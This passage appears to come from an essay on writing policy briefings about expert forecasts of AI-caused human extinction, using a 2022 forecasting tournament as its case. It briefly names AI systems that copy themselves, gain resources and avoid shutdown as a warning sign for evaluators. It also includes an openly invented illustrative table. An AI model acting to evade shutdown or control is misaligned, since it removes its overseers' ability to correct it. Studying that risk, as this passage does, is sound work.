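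The comparison with climate science is weaker than it looks. Climate scientists could gradually settle many of their arguments with temperature records and physical models, but nobody can measure how close AI has come to causing extinction. Bommasani himself acknowledges that focusing on consensus can obscure extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

His other two replies are stronger, partly because he proposes consensus on questions other than the probability of catastrophe. His examples are which tests of AI systems are trustworthy and how to decide which systems a law should cover. Researchers could plausibly agree on both.

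Agreeing on tests would also help with the larger disagreement. A NeurIPS working group could define in advance what would count as finding an AI system that can spread and avoid shutdown, one of the best cruxes in the 2023 collaboration. Otherwise the two sides will probably argue about the definition after the test. The group would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, since AI companies help fund the conference and employ many attendees.

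### One question, written four ways

Suppose a minister asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The four answers below use results from the 2022 tournament unless otherwise stated. The shortest answer gives only a median.

> AI experts put the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%.

An official could tell the minister that the typical expert estimate is a few percent, which is neither negligible nor close to even odds. The official could not say how many experts answered, how far apart their estimates were, what anyone else thought, why the experts gave these answers, or when they gave them. If the writer had quoted the superforecasters instead, the minister would have heard a number one-eighth as large.

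The second version shows the distribution. **The counts in this table are invented** to show the format, but they fit the medians and quartiles in the tournament's results. A real briefing should use the actual answers.

| Estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 4 | 0 |
| Above zero, up to 0.1% | 26 | 2 |
| Above 0.1%, up to 1% | 36 | 8 |
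| Above 1%, up to 10% | 18 | 11 |
| Above 10% | 4 | 8 |

An official could now see that people disagree within each group as well as between groups. If a safeguard were worth its cost only when the risk was above 1%, the official could report that 19 of the 29 AI experts and 22 of the 88 superforecasters put the risk higher than that. The table would not help the official explain the disagreement, decide whom to trust, or know what to watch for.

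The third version describes the camps, using reasons from the tournament and the 2023 collaboration.

> Some forecasters expect society to absorb AI gradually. They think killing everyone would be very hard and would require many things to go wrong before 2100. Others expect AI to overtake people quickly. They think developers do not yet know how to make AI systems pursue the right goals, and that competition encourages carelessness. The first camp would worry more if AI systems were proven able to spread and avoid shutdown, and the second would be reassured if several years passed without such proof. Nobody knows how many experts are in each camp.

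An official could explain to the minister why forecasters disagree, question other experts about each reason, and ask evaluators to look for the warning sign. But the official could not say whether either camp thinks the risk is 0.01% or 50%, or whether any safeguard is worth its cost. The minister might also assume the camps are equal in size, despite the briefing's last sentence.

The fourth version combines the other three in about 150 words.

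> Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but typical forecasts are a few percent or lower. In a 2022 tournament that counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, the median forecast was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters (generalists with good short-range records) and 3% among 29 AI experts. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the highest were near certainty. Forecasters who gave low estimates assumed that society would adapt gradually and that killing everyone is hard, while those who gave high ones assumed that AI could exceed people's ability to control it. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 short-range questions, but superforecasters underestimated AI progress more. The tournament stopped taking answers in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Evidence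 that AI systems can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown would probably raise the low estimates, and several years without such evidence would probably lower the high ones.

An official who read this paragraph could say roughly how large each group thinks the risk is, explain the disagreement, warn the minister that the figures are old, and name something to monitor. The official still could not say which group is right, how much any policy would reduce the risk, how likely extinction is in the next ten years, or what the same people would answer now, after four more years of AI progress and the 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

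A note under the paragraph should add that such evidence would probably narrow the gap only slightly, that the organisers advertised partly on the effective altruism movement's forum, and that participants gave percentages instead of odds.

### A procedure for the writer

1. Choose one outcome and one date, define both, and use the same wording throughout.
2. Rate the evidence and the agreement separately, and explain what evidence is missing.
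3. Put the rough size of the estimates in the first sentence. Then give each group's median, the number of people who answered, how the organisers found them and when they answered.
4. Show the spread, including the highest and lowest answers. Use numbers for anything below 5%.
5. Give the main reasons behind the high and low estimates, and ask people who hold each view to check the description.
6. Ask contributors for objections to particular sentences. Print the serious ones beside those sentences, and mention the most important in the summary.
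7. Name events that would change people's estimates, and define them tightly enough that both sides would recognise one.
8. Explain any change from the previous edition.
9. Give the summary alone to a colleague who has not read the rest, and ask what experts disagree about. If the colleague cannot answer, rewrite the summary.

A minister may read all this and still ask for one number. The adviser should give one, because a minister who gets no answer may settle on fifty-fifty. ODNI's directive similarly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The adviser could reply:

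> In 2022 the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. If you need one number, I would use 1%, but I could not rule out 0.1% or 10%. What decision is it for?

The 1% is the adviser's own judgement, not a survey result, and the adviser should tell the minister so. It is close to the geometric mean of the two groups' medians, which gives the groups equal weight. That is reasonable because they were about equally accurate on the short-range questions. But even the range from 0.1% to 10% leaves out the quarter of AI experts who answered 12% or more.

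The adviser can then work out the best choice at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If it is the same at all three, the minister doesn't need to decide which number is right. If it changes, the minister has to judge which experts' reasons are more convincing, and needs the full paragraph to do so. An analyst calculating expected costs should use the mean of the individual answers instead of the 1%.

The 1% applies only to extinction by 2100. If the minister is deciding how to prepare for a loss of control in the next five years, the adviser should explain that the tournament did not cover that risk and that the 1% is not an estimate of it.
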